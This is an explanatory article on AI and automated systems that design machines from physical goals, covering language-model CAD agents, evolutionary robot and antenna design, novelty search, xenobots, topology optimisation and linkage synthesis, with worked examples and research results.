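# AI Systems That Engineer Machines from Physical Goals

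## From a physical goal to a built machine

A physical goal is a desired change in the world, stated without specifying the machine that should bring it about. Examples include getting a heavy box off the floor and fetching a cup from the back of a high cupboard. Human engineers turn such goals into machines. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed giving the whole job to an AI system, which would plan how to reach the goal, design a machine, test the design in simulation and have the machine made.

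In recent versions of the proposal, the designer is an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a physics simulator and computer-aided design (CAD) software. CAD software represents parts and assemblies precisely enough for a workshop to make them. Because language models write text, they usually produce solid shapes by writing a CAD program, code that generates a part or an assembly when it runs. The agent repeats a design loop in which it proposes a design, tests it, finds out why it failed and revises it. Human engineers follow the same loop and divide it into stages in many different ways, so the exact boundaries between stages matter little.

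### Raising a box

As an invented example, suppose someone wants a 2 kg box raised by 60 cm. The request leaves open whether the box must stay up when the power goes off, whether it may swing, how long the lift may take, and what may power the machine. An agent has to ask about these or make assumptions, and a wrong assumption at this stage spoils all the work that follows. In this example, the box must stay up without power, it may swing a little, and the lift may take up to half a minute. The power comes from a small electric motor with a torque (turning force) of 0.05 newton metres.

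Planning splits the goal into steps, here getting hold of the box, raising it and keeping it up, and works out the physical requirements of each. Raising the box takes work at least equal to its weight times the height, which is 2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.6 m, or about 11.8 joules. A machine can trade force for distance, but it can't reduce this minimum. For example, if the motor pulls with a third of the box's 19.6-newton weight, it must pull three times as far.

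Then the agent has to choose a concept. A ramp 1.8 m long gives that trade, and without friction 6.5 N would move the box up it. With a plausible friction coefficient (0.3, say), the pull rises to about 12 N and the work to about 22 J, nearly half of which turns into heat. The ramp also still needs something to pull the box. A lever with one arm three times as long as the other also needs 6.5 N and wastes very little energy, but it takes up a lot of space. The beam has to be 2.4 m long for the short end to rise 60 cm as the beam swings through 60 degrees, and the pivot has to be 90 cm off the floor so that the long end has room to come down. A winch, which winds a cord onto a drum, takes up little space and runs on rotation, which an electric motor supplies. An agent that compares the three on size and on fit with the motor will probably choose the winch.

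The agent then sizes the winch. On a drum of 2 cm radius, the box exerts a torque of 19.6 N × 0.02 m, or 0.392 N·m, almost eight times the 0.05 N·m the motor can supply. Gears trade speed for torque, at some loss. If 70% of the motor's work gets through them, the gear ratio has to be at least 0.392 / (0.05 × 0.7), or 11.2 to 1. The agent rounds up to 12 to 1 and adds a ratchet, because the box would sink back down if the motor lost power. It writes a CAD program for the drum, the gears and the frame, with the measurements as named values, so that the gear ratio can be changed later by editing one line of code and running the program again.

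The design passes in simulation, where the winch delivers 0.42 N·m and needs 0.39. The next step is fabrication, which means making the parts, for example by 3D printing, and assembling them. In the trial, the winch stalls before the box leaves the floor. The simulator had treated the cord as having no thickness, but the cord is 4 mm thick, so its centre line runs 2.2 cm from the drum's axis and the load is 0.43 N·m. Once the agent has found the cause, the repair is easy, since 15-to-1 gears deliver a little over 0.5 N·m. The simulator must also account for the cord's thickness, or the next winch will fail in the same way.

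The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a machine behaves in simulation and how it behaves when built. One measure of its effect is the share of designs that pass in simulation and then fail when built. The gap affects more than invented winches. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), a benchmark where agents design robots from real parts, spoked wheels that crossed bumps in simulation spun against a real ridge without crossing it.

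The simulated lift and the real one are both functional tests, which check whether a machine does what someone asked of it rather than whether it looks right. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through this loop on a range of mechanisms, including a winch. One agent built the geometry. Another identified the handle, the release and the point where the load attaches, and used them to set up simulated tests of lifting, holding, releasing and locking again. The designing agent received each test's outcome, along with the recorded signals, failed checks and any collisions between parts, and revised the winch. One request, for help in reaching a cup, was carried through to a 3D-printed device that a person operates by hand. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar chain for ordinary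 mechanical engineering, from a concept through CAD and a performance check to structural optimisation, but calls it preliminary and semi-automated and keeps a person overseeing it.

### How much the system may choose

Two systems can follow the same loop but differ greatly in what they can change. The set of designs a method can express is its design space, which can have one of four degrees of openness.

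The narrowest kind of freedom is tuning dimensions. Somebody has already decided that there will be a winch, and the system picks the drum radius and the gear ratio. This can be serious work. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave the language model GPT-6 Astra a stent, a small metal mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel, and let it change about 1650 values in the CAD model with a budget of 15 simulations of roughly two hours each. The agent lowered the strain in the stent's bends, by the measure they had set, by 32%. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, managed about a tenth on the same budget and then stopped improving. The result was still a stent, of course, and people had written the simulation set-up and decided which values could vary. (Even that boundary moved a little: in the pilot sessions the list of adjustable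 values grew at the agent's request.)

A system that arranges given parts has more freedom. It can join the supplied motors, gears and beams in any way, so nobody has decided in advance that the result will be a winch, but it cannot make other parts. For example, agents in BesiegeField, an earlier test that Zhang and colleagues describe, assemble standard blocks in a game-based simulator. *RoboBuilder* goes slightly further, since its agents can also design one type of part for printing.

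When the system chooses the concept, it is given only the goal, so it can use a ramp, a lever, a winch or anything else it can draw. This freedom makes testing harder. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an alarm that must go off by itself at a set time. One design might run on a falling weight that someone has to raise first, and another on a mainspring that someone has to wind. A test written for one makes no sense for the other, although both are good alarms, so the tester has to work out how each candidate operates before checking it.

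A more advanced system would also choose the problem itself. For example, it would observe a workshop, detect that people keep hurting their backs, and conclude that boxes need to be raised.

These degrees measure freedom and are a poor guide to difficulty. A stent with 1650 adjustable values is a harder engineering problem than a toy crane from a kit with five kinds of block. But the degrees help show what the proposal adds to two older kinds of automation. Planning for a fixed robot searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal; if the gripper is too narrow for the box, there is no plan. Optimising a fixed part searches for better measurements, so it never gets beyond the first degree. The software doesn't decide what sort of machine to build in either case, and that decision is most of what people mean by inventing a machine.

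### A robot that prints its own tools

*The Robot Engineer* (Sammut, Sheh and colleagues, 2015), an early proposal, addresses the limits of fixed robots in rescue work. Nobody knows before a building collapses what kind of robot the rubble will require, so the paper suggests that a rescue team carry a few robots, a stock of standard parts and a fast 3D printer, and have a program design the tools on the spot.

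Sammut and colleagues took their method from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that infers general rules, written as logical statements, from examples and background knowledge. The robot has a library of actions, each listed with the conditions it requires and the changes it causes. Suppose the robot has to get into the next room, but none of its grippers fits the door handle. No action in the library can then satisfy the conditions for opening the door. The method uses these unmet conditions to start specifying a tool, which is suitable if it would make them true.

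Earlier experience helps the robot choose the tool's shape. In the example, the robot has watched a trainer pull a box out of a tube with a hook and has tried other tools in other positions. It has learned that the tool must have a hook at its end, at a right angle, and that the hook must touch the back of the box. This rule determines the kind of tool but not the length of the hook, so the robot searches for the dimensions by trial and error in a simulator. A design program then checks strength and weight, and another program works out how to print the tool layer by layer. Later stages report failures to earlier ones. If no hook of the necessary length would be strong enough, the planner receives that limit as a new constraint and must produce a different specification.

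The 2015 paper described a complete design loop in which the system could choose the concept and even design whole robots by adapting designs from a library, but the work was preliminary and the paper reported no results. *A cognitive robot equipped with autonomous tool innovation expertise* (Wicaksono and Sammut, 2020) reported results with a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, starting with the hook and the tube. The robot needed twelve rounds in simulation to learn which hooks worked and how to place them, followed by real-world trials. The researchers then swapped in a longer tube, which made the hook too short. The background knowledge listed three handle lengths: short, medium and long. The program relaxed "medium" to "any length", selected "long", and used a constraint solver to turn the word into measurements. The longer hook got the cube out in all five simulated runs, and the robot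 then tried a printed one in the real world. The program adapted a doorstop in much the same way. When the wedge couldn't hold a bigger door, the program first tried a shorter wedge, which failed in simulation, and then a longer one, which held. Wicaksono's doctoral thesis, *A Relational Approach to Tool Creation by a Robot* (2020), added a lever to the list of tools.

The robot did respond to failure by producing a new physical tool, which very few systems had done at the time. But the new tools differ from the old ones only in length. On the scale above, that counts as tuning a dimension, which is far below the door handle, and the researchers had written down the three possible settings by hand.

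*Learning to Design and Use Tools for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) later replaced the logic with learning. A trained policy set a tool's measurements to suit the task, a 3D printer made the tool, and a control policy used it on a real robot arm to fetch a cube or lift a cup. The researchers also tested four of the printed tools on the same twelve cube positions. No tool succeeded at all twelve, but one failed at only two, and another tool handled both. This is small but fairly direct evidence for fitting the machine to the goal rather than relying on one good tool.

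### A factory that finds its own work

In *AutoFac*, Nitschke and Howard (2021) proposed a far more ambitious system, a combined robot factory and laboratory that would be placed on another planet or the sea floor with a stock of materials and a mission such as mining. It would observe its surroundings and feed the observations into a simulator, where it would evolve robots by generating many variants of body and controller, keeping the best performers and varying those again. It would then print the best robots and deploy them. Data from these robots would improve the simulator, and the robots would be recycled into raw material for the next generation. Nitschke and Howard imagine this cycle continuing for years or decades.

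AutoFac is the only proposal here that reaches the fourth degree, because it would also discover its own tasks. Its users would supply the mission, and the factory would decide what to explore, which experiments to run, and which robot to build for each. Nitschke and Howard place it between two extremes of evolutionary robotics. In one, evolution adjusts the behaviour of a fixed body against a given score. In the other, there is no score, and whatever survives and reproduces carries on.

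AutoFac remains a proposal. Nitschke and Howard argue that the prerequisite technologies have worked in experiments, citing 3D-printed robots, self-healing soft materials and self-assembling robots. This is a much weaker claim than saying that such technologies would work together, unattended, for a decade, and they concede that significant advances are still needed.

### "Make me a chair"

*Text to Robotic Assembly of Multi Component Objects* (Kyaw, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its partners at Google DeepMind and Autodesk. Its aims are more modest, but its robot arm builds real furniture. The user types a request such as "make me a chair", and a generative model from Autodesk turns it into a mesh, a three-dimensional surface in the shape of a chair. A mesh has no separate parts for a robot to assemble, so the program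 divides the shape into a regular grid of cubes, each the size of a real building block.

Each object is built from structural cubes and flat panels. The cubes are light lattices with 16 small magnets on each side, arranged so that neighbours snap together in the right position. The panels attach to the cubes and give the object a usable surface. The grid determines where the cubes go. Placing the panels is harder because it depends on what the object is for. A stool needs a flat seat, while a lamp may need panels around its shade.

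The system makes that decision with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input (here Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra training). The model first receives the request, a picture of the mesh and the type of part, and names the places that need panels, such as the seat and backrest of a chair. Meanwhile, the program merges the cube faces into larger surfaces and numbers them, leaving out those that face inward or downward, which the arm might not be able to reach. The model then gets the numbered picture and matches "seat" and "backrest" to, say, surfaces 4 and 6. If the user objects ("I want panels on the seat"), the model chooses again with the objection as part of its input. The output is a list of positions and part types, sorted from the bottom up so that each new part touches something already in place. A UR20 industrial robot arm takes the cubes from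 a conveyor belt and the panels from a stack and assembles the chair. It has also built a shelf, a lamp, a round coffee table and a wide bowl.

To see whether the model placed panels sensibly, Kyaw and colleagues showed 32 people five objects, each with panels placed in three different ways, and asked them to tick every version they found acceptable. On average, 90.6% accepted the model's placement, 59.4% accepted that of a simple rule that puts panels on every upward-facing surface, and 2.5% accepted random placement. For the table and the shelf, everyone accepted both the model's placement and the rule's. The whole difference between the two came from the chair (96.9% against 18.8%), the lamp and the trash can, where it helps to know what the object is for.

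Zewe (2025) described the result more loosely in MIT's own account, *Robot, make me a chair*, writing that more than 90 percent of participants preferred the objects that the system made. But participants could accept all three versions or none, rather than picking a favourite, and they judged only where the panels went in pictures. The paper reports no load test, so the study doesn't show whether the chair can support a seated person. The pipeline includes the loop's goal, concept (from the mesh generator), layout and fabrication stages, but no functional test, and only the user's opinion sends a design back for revision.

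The system's design space is also small. It arranges given parts, cubes and panels, and the language model decides only which surfaces get a panel. Nothing it builds moves, but according to Zewe, the researchers want to add gears and hinges. A picture will then no longer be enough to judge the result.

### Where people disagree

Researchers who evolve or search for machines by computer say that automated search already produces new designs, and Nitschke and Howard expect it to reach machines that human designers could not have conceived. Others think that language-model agents, which can write CAD programs and read simulation results, can work as general engineers across many kinds of machine. Sceptics reply that these systems only rearrange what people supplied, whether a stack of magnetic cubes, a list of three handle lengths or 1650 adjustable values. Researchers also disagree about autonomy.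 Nitschke and Howard want a factory that runs without human intervention in places where nobody can go, while Kyaw told Zewe that the user should stay involved because people's preferences differ too much for any single ideal model.

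## The view that automated search already produces new designs

Researchers who design machines with evolutionary algorithms think that software has been inventing things since the 1990s. They argue that invention needs only a source of variation and a test. If a program changes designs at random, tests the results and builds on whatever does better, useful machines will accumulate, even though nothing in the program understands levers, friction or radio waves. Biological evolution produced wings and eyes in this way. Over three decades, these researchers have built several machines that support their argument, including an antenna that flew in space.

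### Variation and selection

An evolutionary algorithm is a search program that imitates this process. People supply an encoding, which is a way to write any design as data, and a set of random changes that the program can make to the data. They also supply a score, called fitness, that measures how well a design does its job.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 are a good example. Sims, a computer graphics researcher, wanted animated creatures that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light in a simulated world. He encoded each creature as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. Each node described a rigid block, the joint that attached it to the next block, and a small circuit of artificial neurons to drive the joint. A node could connect to itself, so one description of a segment could produce a chain of segments. Because the graph described both the body and its control,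 this was co-design, in which a program chooses a machine's body and its control program together.

A typical run went as follows:

1. Create 300 random graphs.
2. Grow a creature from each graph, simulate it for about ten seconds and score it, for example on swimming speed.
3. Keep the best fifth, which is 60 creatures, and delete the rest.
4. Fill the 240 empty places with offspring, giving the best survivors the most. About 40% of the offspring are altered copies of one parent, and the others combine the graphs of two parents.
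5. Return to step 2 with the new generation, and stop after 50 to 100 generations.

The search requires no theory of swimming, because a random change that makes a creature faster stays in the population and later changes build on it. Some runs produced water snakes with many segments, and others produced swimmers with paired flippers. On land, creatures crept like inchworms, hopped, or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Separate runs with the same score often produced completely different ways of moving. A hundred generations took about three hours on a supercomputer with 32 processors. But the creatures existed only in simulation, and Sims suggested that a later encoding should allow only bodies that someone could build.

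### Robots out of a printer

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) used automated search to design machines from bars with ball joints at the ends, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons. The search began with 200 machines that had no bars or neurons. Fitness was the distance a machine's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network.

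Each new machine was a copy of an existing one with at least one random change. Each copy had a 10% chance of a small change to the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection, a 3% chance of splitting a bar or a joint to make room for more structure, a 3% chance of attaching a neuron to a bar or detaching it, and a 1% chance of adding or removing a loose piece. Usually nothing moved for tens of generations, because any movement required a neural network with a varying output and a connection from it to a bar. After 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations, the search produced crawling machines with about 20 building blocks.

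Another program turned the stick figures into solid parts, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece, with the balls already inside their sockets. People snapped in the motors. The three finished robots moved the same way as their simulated versions, but two of them covered much less distance. After correction for the smaller scale of the printed bodies, one robot travelled 38.4 cm against 38.5 cm in simulation, another 22.5 cm against 59.6 cm, and the third 23.4 cm against 85.1 cm. The simulator had modelled friction badly, so the real limbs slipped.

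One of the three was symmetrical, with two side limbs that pushed while the central body pulled back. The code neither specified nor rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack think symmetrical machines probably travel in straighter lines and so get further from the start. Symmetry here is a small example of what supporters of the view have in mind, a feature that makes engineering sense but that no engineer put there.

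### An antenna for three satellites

The antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission is better evidence than a robot that crawls 20 cm, because it met a practical need and competed with a conventional design for the same job. The mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite needed antennas that fitted inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide, weighed less than 165 g, sent on one frequency and received on another, and gave a strong enough signal over a wide band of angles.

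Linden, Hornby and colleagues encoded an antenna as a list of construction instructions, such as "add this much wire in the current direction" or "turn by this angle". The program searched for the antenna with the lowest score, which was the product of three penalties. The first measured how poorly the antenna matched the radio at the two frequencies, which determines how much power is reflected back. The second measured how far the signal strength fell short of the target, and the third counted the directions in which the signal was below the permitted minimum. According to SpaceNews, the search started from random designs and took about ten hours. NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, adds that two algorithms with different encodings and scores both produced antennas that met the initial requirements, so the result did not depend on one encoding.

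The antenna that flew in March 2006 looks like a badly bent paper clip. Linden and colleagues doubt that an expert would have produced such a shape. They tested it on a model of the satellite against a contractor's conventionally designed antenna, a set of wires wound into a helix. With two of the contractor's antennas, one at each end of the satellite, efficiency was 38%. Replacing one with an evolved antenna raised it to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and make, compared with five for the contractor's. This comparison includes only one human design, so it doesn't show that people couldn't have done better. But the contractor was trying to solve the same problem for a real customer, and most demonstrations of automated design lack such a comparison.

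### A circuit with unexplained parts

The best case for invention without understanding comes from electronics. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells change functions and connections when a computer loads a string of bits into it. Every candidate ran on the real chip rather than in a simulator, and the computer measured its output.

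The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the tones, but the circuit had none. It had 100 cells that each responded within nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasted about a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible. Thompson used a population of 50 circuits, each encoded as 1800 bits, and scored each one by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant five volts whatever the input. By about generation 4100 the output was clean, and Thompson stopped the search after 5000 generations, which had taken two to three weeks.

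Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked by holding the output of one cell at a time constant and checking whether the circuit performed worse. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when their outputs were held constant, and in one case it failed badly. He suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers normally try to keep out of their circuits.

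His explanation supports the whole view. In his account, human designers have to understand what they build, so they divide it into modules, limit how the modules can affect one another, and add a clock to keep them in step. These rules make design possible but rule out most of the circuits that the chip could form. A search that selects circuits only by what they do doesn't need to understand them, so it can ignore the rules and find circuits that the rules exclude.

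This freedom made the circuit depend on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly only over the original temperature range of about 10°C, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip. But another member of the final population scored almost perfectly in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures, so that selection would favour circuits that worked on all of them. He also thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

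### Dropping the objective

Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because the score registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Circuits that were slightly better than their parents scored no higher, so evolution could not select them. An evolutionary algorithm needs a series of small improvements that leads from the first random designs to a good one, and for many problems, improving the score step by step leads to the wrong design.

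Suppose a search scores machines by how far they lift a box, and its population already contains some fairly good levers. A random change produces the first crude winch, which slips and lifts the box less far than the levers do. The search discards the winch, so later changes can't add a ratchet to stop it slipping. Researchers call such a score deceptive because following it leads away from the best solution.

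Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced novelty search in 2008, proposed dropping the objective altogether. Novelty search keeps the cycle of variation and selection but rewards a design for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program first describes each design's behaviour by a few numbers, such as where a crawling machine comes to rest. It then measures the distance d between this behaviour and the behaviours of earlier designs, and averages the distances to the k nearest:

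novelty(x) = [d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ)] / k

Here x is the new design, and y₁ to yₖ are the k earlier designs that behave most like it. With k = 3, a crawler that stops 2, 3 and 4 cm from where its three nearest predecessors stopped has a novelty of 3 cm. One that stops 20, 25 and 30 cm away has a novelty of 25 cm and is more likely to reproduce, even if it crawled in the wrong direction. The program stores novel designs in an archive, so a behaviour stops being novel once the search has covered it.

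The argument for novelty search is that the steps towards an ambitious invention often don't resemble the invention. Selecting for resemblance to the goal therefore discards them, while novelty search keeps the slipping winch because no earlier machine moved the box like that. The method also tends to produce more complicated behaviour over time. Machines that simply fall over can end up in only a limited number of places, and once a population has reached them all, a machine has to do something else to be new. Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The population usually got stuck in a dead end when they selected robots for being close to the goal, but nearly always found a way through when they selected for novelty alone.

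A maze suits the method because two numbers describe the robot's final position and the walls limit the possible positions. If the description covered every joint of a complicated machine at every moment, almost any random movement would count as new, and the search could wander indefinitely. Someone has to decide which differences count, which can take nearly as much thought as designing a good score.

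### Frog cells and silicone

A milder remedy is to keep the goal but also require varied designs. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* to design xenobots, tiny organisms assembled from the cells of the African clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*. They used small cubes of passive skin tissue and contracting heart tissue as building blocks, and scored each design by the distance it travelled in ten simulated seconds. They ran the evolutionary algorithm 100 times from different random starts, with extra pressure to maintain variety within each run, and took the best design from each run.

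Two filters then reduced the 100 designs. Nobody could predict exactly when the heart cells would contract, so the first filter varied the timing at random and kept the designs that still moved well. The second removed shapes that living tissue would not hold, such as those with small gaps, which developing cells tend to close. It also gave priority to designs with plenty of passive tissue, which would leave room for a payload later.

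The bodies that evolved in the first round bounded, with no part touching the ground for an average of 47% of the gait cycle, which real tissue could not do. The researchers used failures like this to set constraints for the next round. They then built six copies of one design, shaping the tissue by hand with forceps and a fine hot wire. Over 27 trials, the organisms moved in the direction that the simulation had predicted. When turned upside down, they travelled significantly less far, as did the simulated design. The shape produced by the search therefore mattered, and an arbitrary lump of beating heart tissue is unlikely to have done as well.

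All these searches are wasteful because most random changes make a design worse. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023) describes a much faster method from Sam Kriegman, the first author of the xenobot paper, and his colleagues. It uses gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. A special simulator calculates how a small change to each part of the body would affect the distance travelled, so the program can change the whole body at once in ways that should increase that distance. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs*, Kriegman described this as a way to see whether a mutation would be good or bad.

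The program started with a random shape that didn't move. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, it had produced a robot that walked at up to half a body length per second. Lipson and Pollack had needed about 100,000 evaluations, although for a different kind of body. The program repeatedly produced legs without being told to. The researchers cast the best design in silicone, at about the size of a bar of soap, and pumped air into its hollows, which acted like muscles. The silicone copies walked, but only straight ahead. Kriegman told Scientific American that he was excited to see them move in the right direction, or at all.

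This method improves a single body by calculation, rather than by variation and selection in the original sense. Because it keeps no population, it can get stuck more easily if it starts from a bad design. But it still fits the wider claim that a search with a score and a simulator can find a body plan that no person designed.

### Topology optimisation

Industry has for decades used a similar calculation, called topology optimisation, to design parts that don't move. It determines where a part should have material and where it should have holes. An engineer specifies the space the part may occupy, the points where it attaches, the loads it has to carry and how much material it may contain. The software looks for the stiffest part that meets these conditions.

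It divides the space into small cells and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). These densities are the variables, and a grid with 100 cells along each side has a million of them. The quantity to minimise is compliance, the opposite of stiffness. For a single load, compliance is the force multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves. A bracket that sags 2 mm under 100 N has a compliance of 0.2 joules, and a stiffer one has less. In symbols, the problem is:

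minimise C = F · u, subject to ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … + ρₙvₙ ≤ V

F stands for the loads, u for the displacements they cause, ρ for the density of each cell, v for its volume, and V for the limit on material. Without that limit, the stiffest design would be a solid block.

In each round, the software calculates how the part deforms, and from that how much each cell's density affects the compliance. It then moves material from cells that contribute little to stiffness to cells that contribute a lot. Half-solid cells would be hard to manufacture, so a common version makes them inefficient by setting stiffness proportional to the cube of density. A cell at density 0.5 then uses half the material of a solid cell but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. Most cells end up nearly solid or nearly empty, and the resulting shape often looks like bone or roots.

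NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses the approach to design brackets and instrument mounts, which it calls "evolved structures", although topology optimisation does not normally breed designs. An engineer enters the attachment points, the loads and the regions the part must avoid, and the software proposes a shape for the engineer to check. Mobility Engineering's *Physical Designs by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on a partnership with NASA, predicts a massive change in how engineers develop CAD models. It warns, however, that the work still needs careful human input, as well as digital manufacturing to do it quickly.

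Topology optimisation goes further than tuning dimensions, because it also determines how many struts a bracket has and where they meet. It can't replace the bracket with a hinge, even if a hinge would do the job better. Still, it is probably the most useful result of automated search so far, and supporters can cite it against the claim that such methods produce only laboratory curiosities.

### A machine that draws a heart

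*Creative Synthesis of Kinematic Mechanisms* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University, applies the idea to machines with moving parts, but replaces evolution with learning from examples. It deals with linkages, which are rigid bars joined by pivots or sliders. When a motor turns one bar, a chosen point on another traces a curve. Calculating the curve from the linkage is straightforward, but finding a linkage that traces a given curve is much harder, partly because different linkages may trace the same curve. *LinkD* (2026), which addresses the same problem, notes that most existing methods handle only predefined types of linkage, typically with four or six bars, and need a separate model for each arrangement.

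Lin and colleagues treated the problem as translating one picture into another. A program built linkages from three starting points by repeatedly adding a new point and connecting it to two existing ones. Five rounds give 3 × 6 × 10 × 15 × 21, or 56,700, combinations. After removing duplicates, redundant bars and other unwanted cases, the researchers had 396 structures with up to five added points, and 396 versions with a slider. They varied the measurements, simulated the motion and saved each result as a pair of images, one of the linkage and one of its curve. Colours in the curve showed how fast the point was moving, and colours in the linkage distinguished the fixed bar, the driven bar, the other bars and the joints.

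In the model, one network compresses a picture of a curve into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a picture of a linkage. Two more networks turn such lists back into pictures. The model is trained to reproduce each picture, to give a curve and its linkage similar lists, and to produce the correct linkage from the curve's list and the correct curve from the linkage's. After training, a user can enter a new curve, and the model sends the curve's list to the network that draws linkages.

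Columbia Engineering's own description, *Can AI Build a Machine that Draws a Heart?*, compares the system to a child with a construction set that tests its ideas in simulation and learns from its mistakes. In the paper, however, simulation provides the training examples, and the mistakes are differences between the model's picture and the stored one. The model doesn't test a linkage and revise it after a failure, as a design loop would.

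The paper's scores also measure pictures. With the largest network, the typical error on four-bar linkages was equivalent to about 4% of the full brightness range per pixel. Because a linkage diagram is mostly background, a bar that is slightly too short may barely affect the score but still prevent the machine from turning. In another test, the model drew a linkage from a curve and then predicted that linkage's curve, again with a small error, but this prediction came from the trained model rather than a physics simulator. The paper shows example pictures but gives no scores for the set with the most complicated linkages, which has 55 different structures.

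The physical copy is better evidence. According to Columbia Engineering, the model designed a mechanism from a picture of a heart, and the copy that a colleague built traced the heart. The model handles only flat mechanisms that a single motor can drive, and its answers are sometimes blurred. Jiong Lin, who led the work, says a blurred answer could mean that the model has found no solution or that there are several, and the team doesn't know which. Jialong Ning, who co-led it, says people can't yet learn new design principles from the model.

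Lipson, who had printed the crawling robots 25 years earlier, expects such systems to reach parts of the design space that unaided human imagination could not, and says that people have been confined to a tiny part of it. The results so far are more modest, since most of the new linkages probably have familiar arrangements of bars with new measurements. Finding those measurements, however, is the part that engineers find hard.

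### Who defines the space

The main objection to this view is that people define the design space and the program only searches it. The view's supporters describe their work in much the same way. Linden and colleagues write that the engineer chooses the antenna's basic form and the algorithm searches "in the space defined by the engineer". *Combining Computational and Social Effort for Collaborative Problem Solving* says that for another algorithm, which researchers often use to evolve robot bodies, the user defines the space and must also supply the function that scores the designs.

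The ST5 antenna shows how much the encoding can matter. The first evolved antenna had four identical arms because the engineers had built that symmetry into the encoding. Then NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, and the satellites also needed a signal along the antenna's axis. The signals from four identical arms cancel out in that direction, so no antenna in the original search space could meet the new requirement. The engineers, not the program, recognised this and changed the encoding to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to make accurately. The program then found the shape of the antenna that flew, less than a month after the requirements changed.

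Supporters reply that a person can define a search space without knowing what designs it contains. Thompson's 1800 bits allow 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, a number with 542 digits, and his search tested about 250,000 of them. He had not imagined the configuration with the disconnected cells.

The size of a design space doesn't settle whether searching it can produce new designs. The space for the stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned was enormous but contained only stents. The reply is strongest where a space contains different ways of doing the job. Lipson and Pollack's bars and neurons could form a machine that ratchets itself along the floor, one that pushes with its sides while pulling back its middle, and others that shuffle sideways like crabs. The encoding describes none of these ways of moving, only how to join bars and neurons. People also narrow the space when they design without a computer.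 *Biological Robots*, a review of machines built from living cells, argues that people can handle this kind of design problem only after reducing the range of possible solutions.

Lipson and Pollack conclude from this that the building blocks should be as small as possible, because every ready-made component brings in its designer's assumptions. In theory, the blocks could be atoms, constrained only by the laws of physics. But they also note that larger components had helped earlier searches reach acceptable designs sooner, while leaving fewer possible designs to explore. Even with bars and neurons, their own search ran for tens of generations before anything moved. With atoms, almost every random combination would be useless, so there would be no basis for selecting one over another.

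## The view that language-model agents can work as general engineers

An evolutionary search begins with random designs, so it needs either ready-made components or a very large number of trials. A language model can begin with a sensible guess because its training text describes a great many mechanisms. When asked for a winch, for example, it can propose a drum, gears and a ratchet. The details are often wrong, such as a gear that is too small or a hook that misses its catch, but the model can use results from a simulator to find these errors and change the design.

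Supporters of this view think that broad knowledge and test feedback together could make one system a general engineer, able to design a door latch, a gear reducer or a circuit board. Evolutionary methods need a new encoding and a new score for each kind of machine. When NASA changed the orbit of its three satellites, engineers had to rewrite the encoding before the search could find a suitable antenna. An agent writes its own program to describe a design, so in principle it could make such a change itself. The model would have to know something useful about many kinds of machine and be able to use a failed test to repair the design.

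### How the agent works

The software around the model, called a harness, runs the commands that the model writes and returns the output as text.

The work starts with a CAD program. For example, the drum of a small winch takes three lines in CadQuery, a library for the programming language Python:

```python
radius, length, shaft = 20, 40, 8
drum = cq.Workplane("XY").circle(radius).extrude(length)
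drum = drum.faces(">Z").workplane().hole(shaft)
```

The first line sets the measurements in millimetres. The second draws a circle and extends it into a cylinder, and the third drills a hole for the shaft through the top face. Running the program produces an exact solid that a workshop can print or machine. The model can write another line to add a rim that stops the cord slipping off. Since a program like this can describe nearly any rigid part, the agent can design far more than it could with a box of standard blocks.

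The agent then specifies which parts turn on a pin, which ones slide, what they weigh, and where a hand or a motor pushes. The simulator calculates and records the forces and movements in tiny time steps. Accurate simulation is slow. In FunCADBench, a set of mechanical design tasks that Zhang and colleagues built, simulating every contact between the teeth of a three-stage gear reducer would take an estimated 89 minutes for six seconds of motion, based on the average time per step. Simulating 1.2 seconds of a different design took less than two and a half minutes with a formula that passes the torque from one gear to the next without modelling the teeth. A formal test can last at most five minutes, so the agents may use such shortcuts if they declare them.

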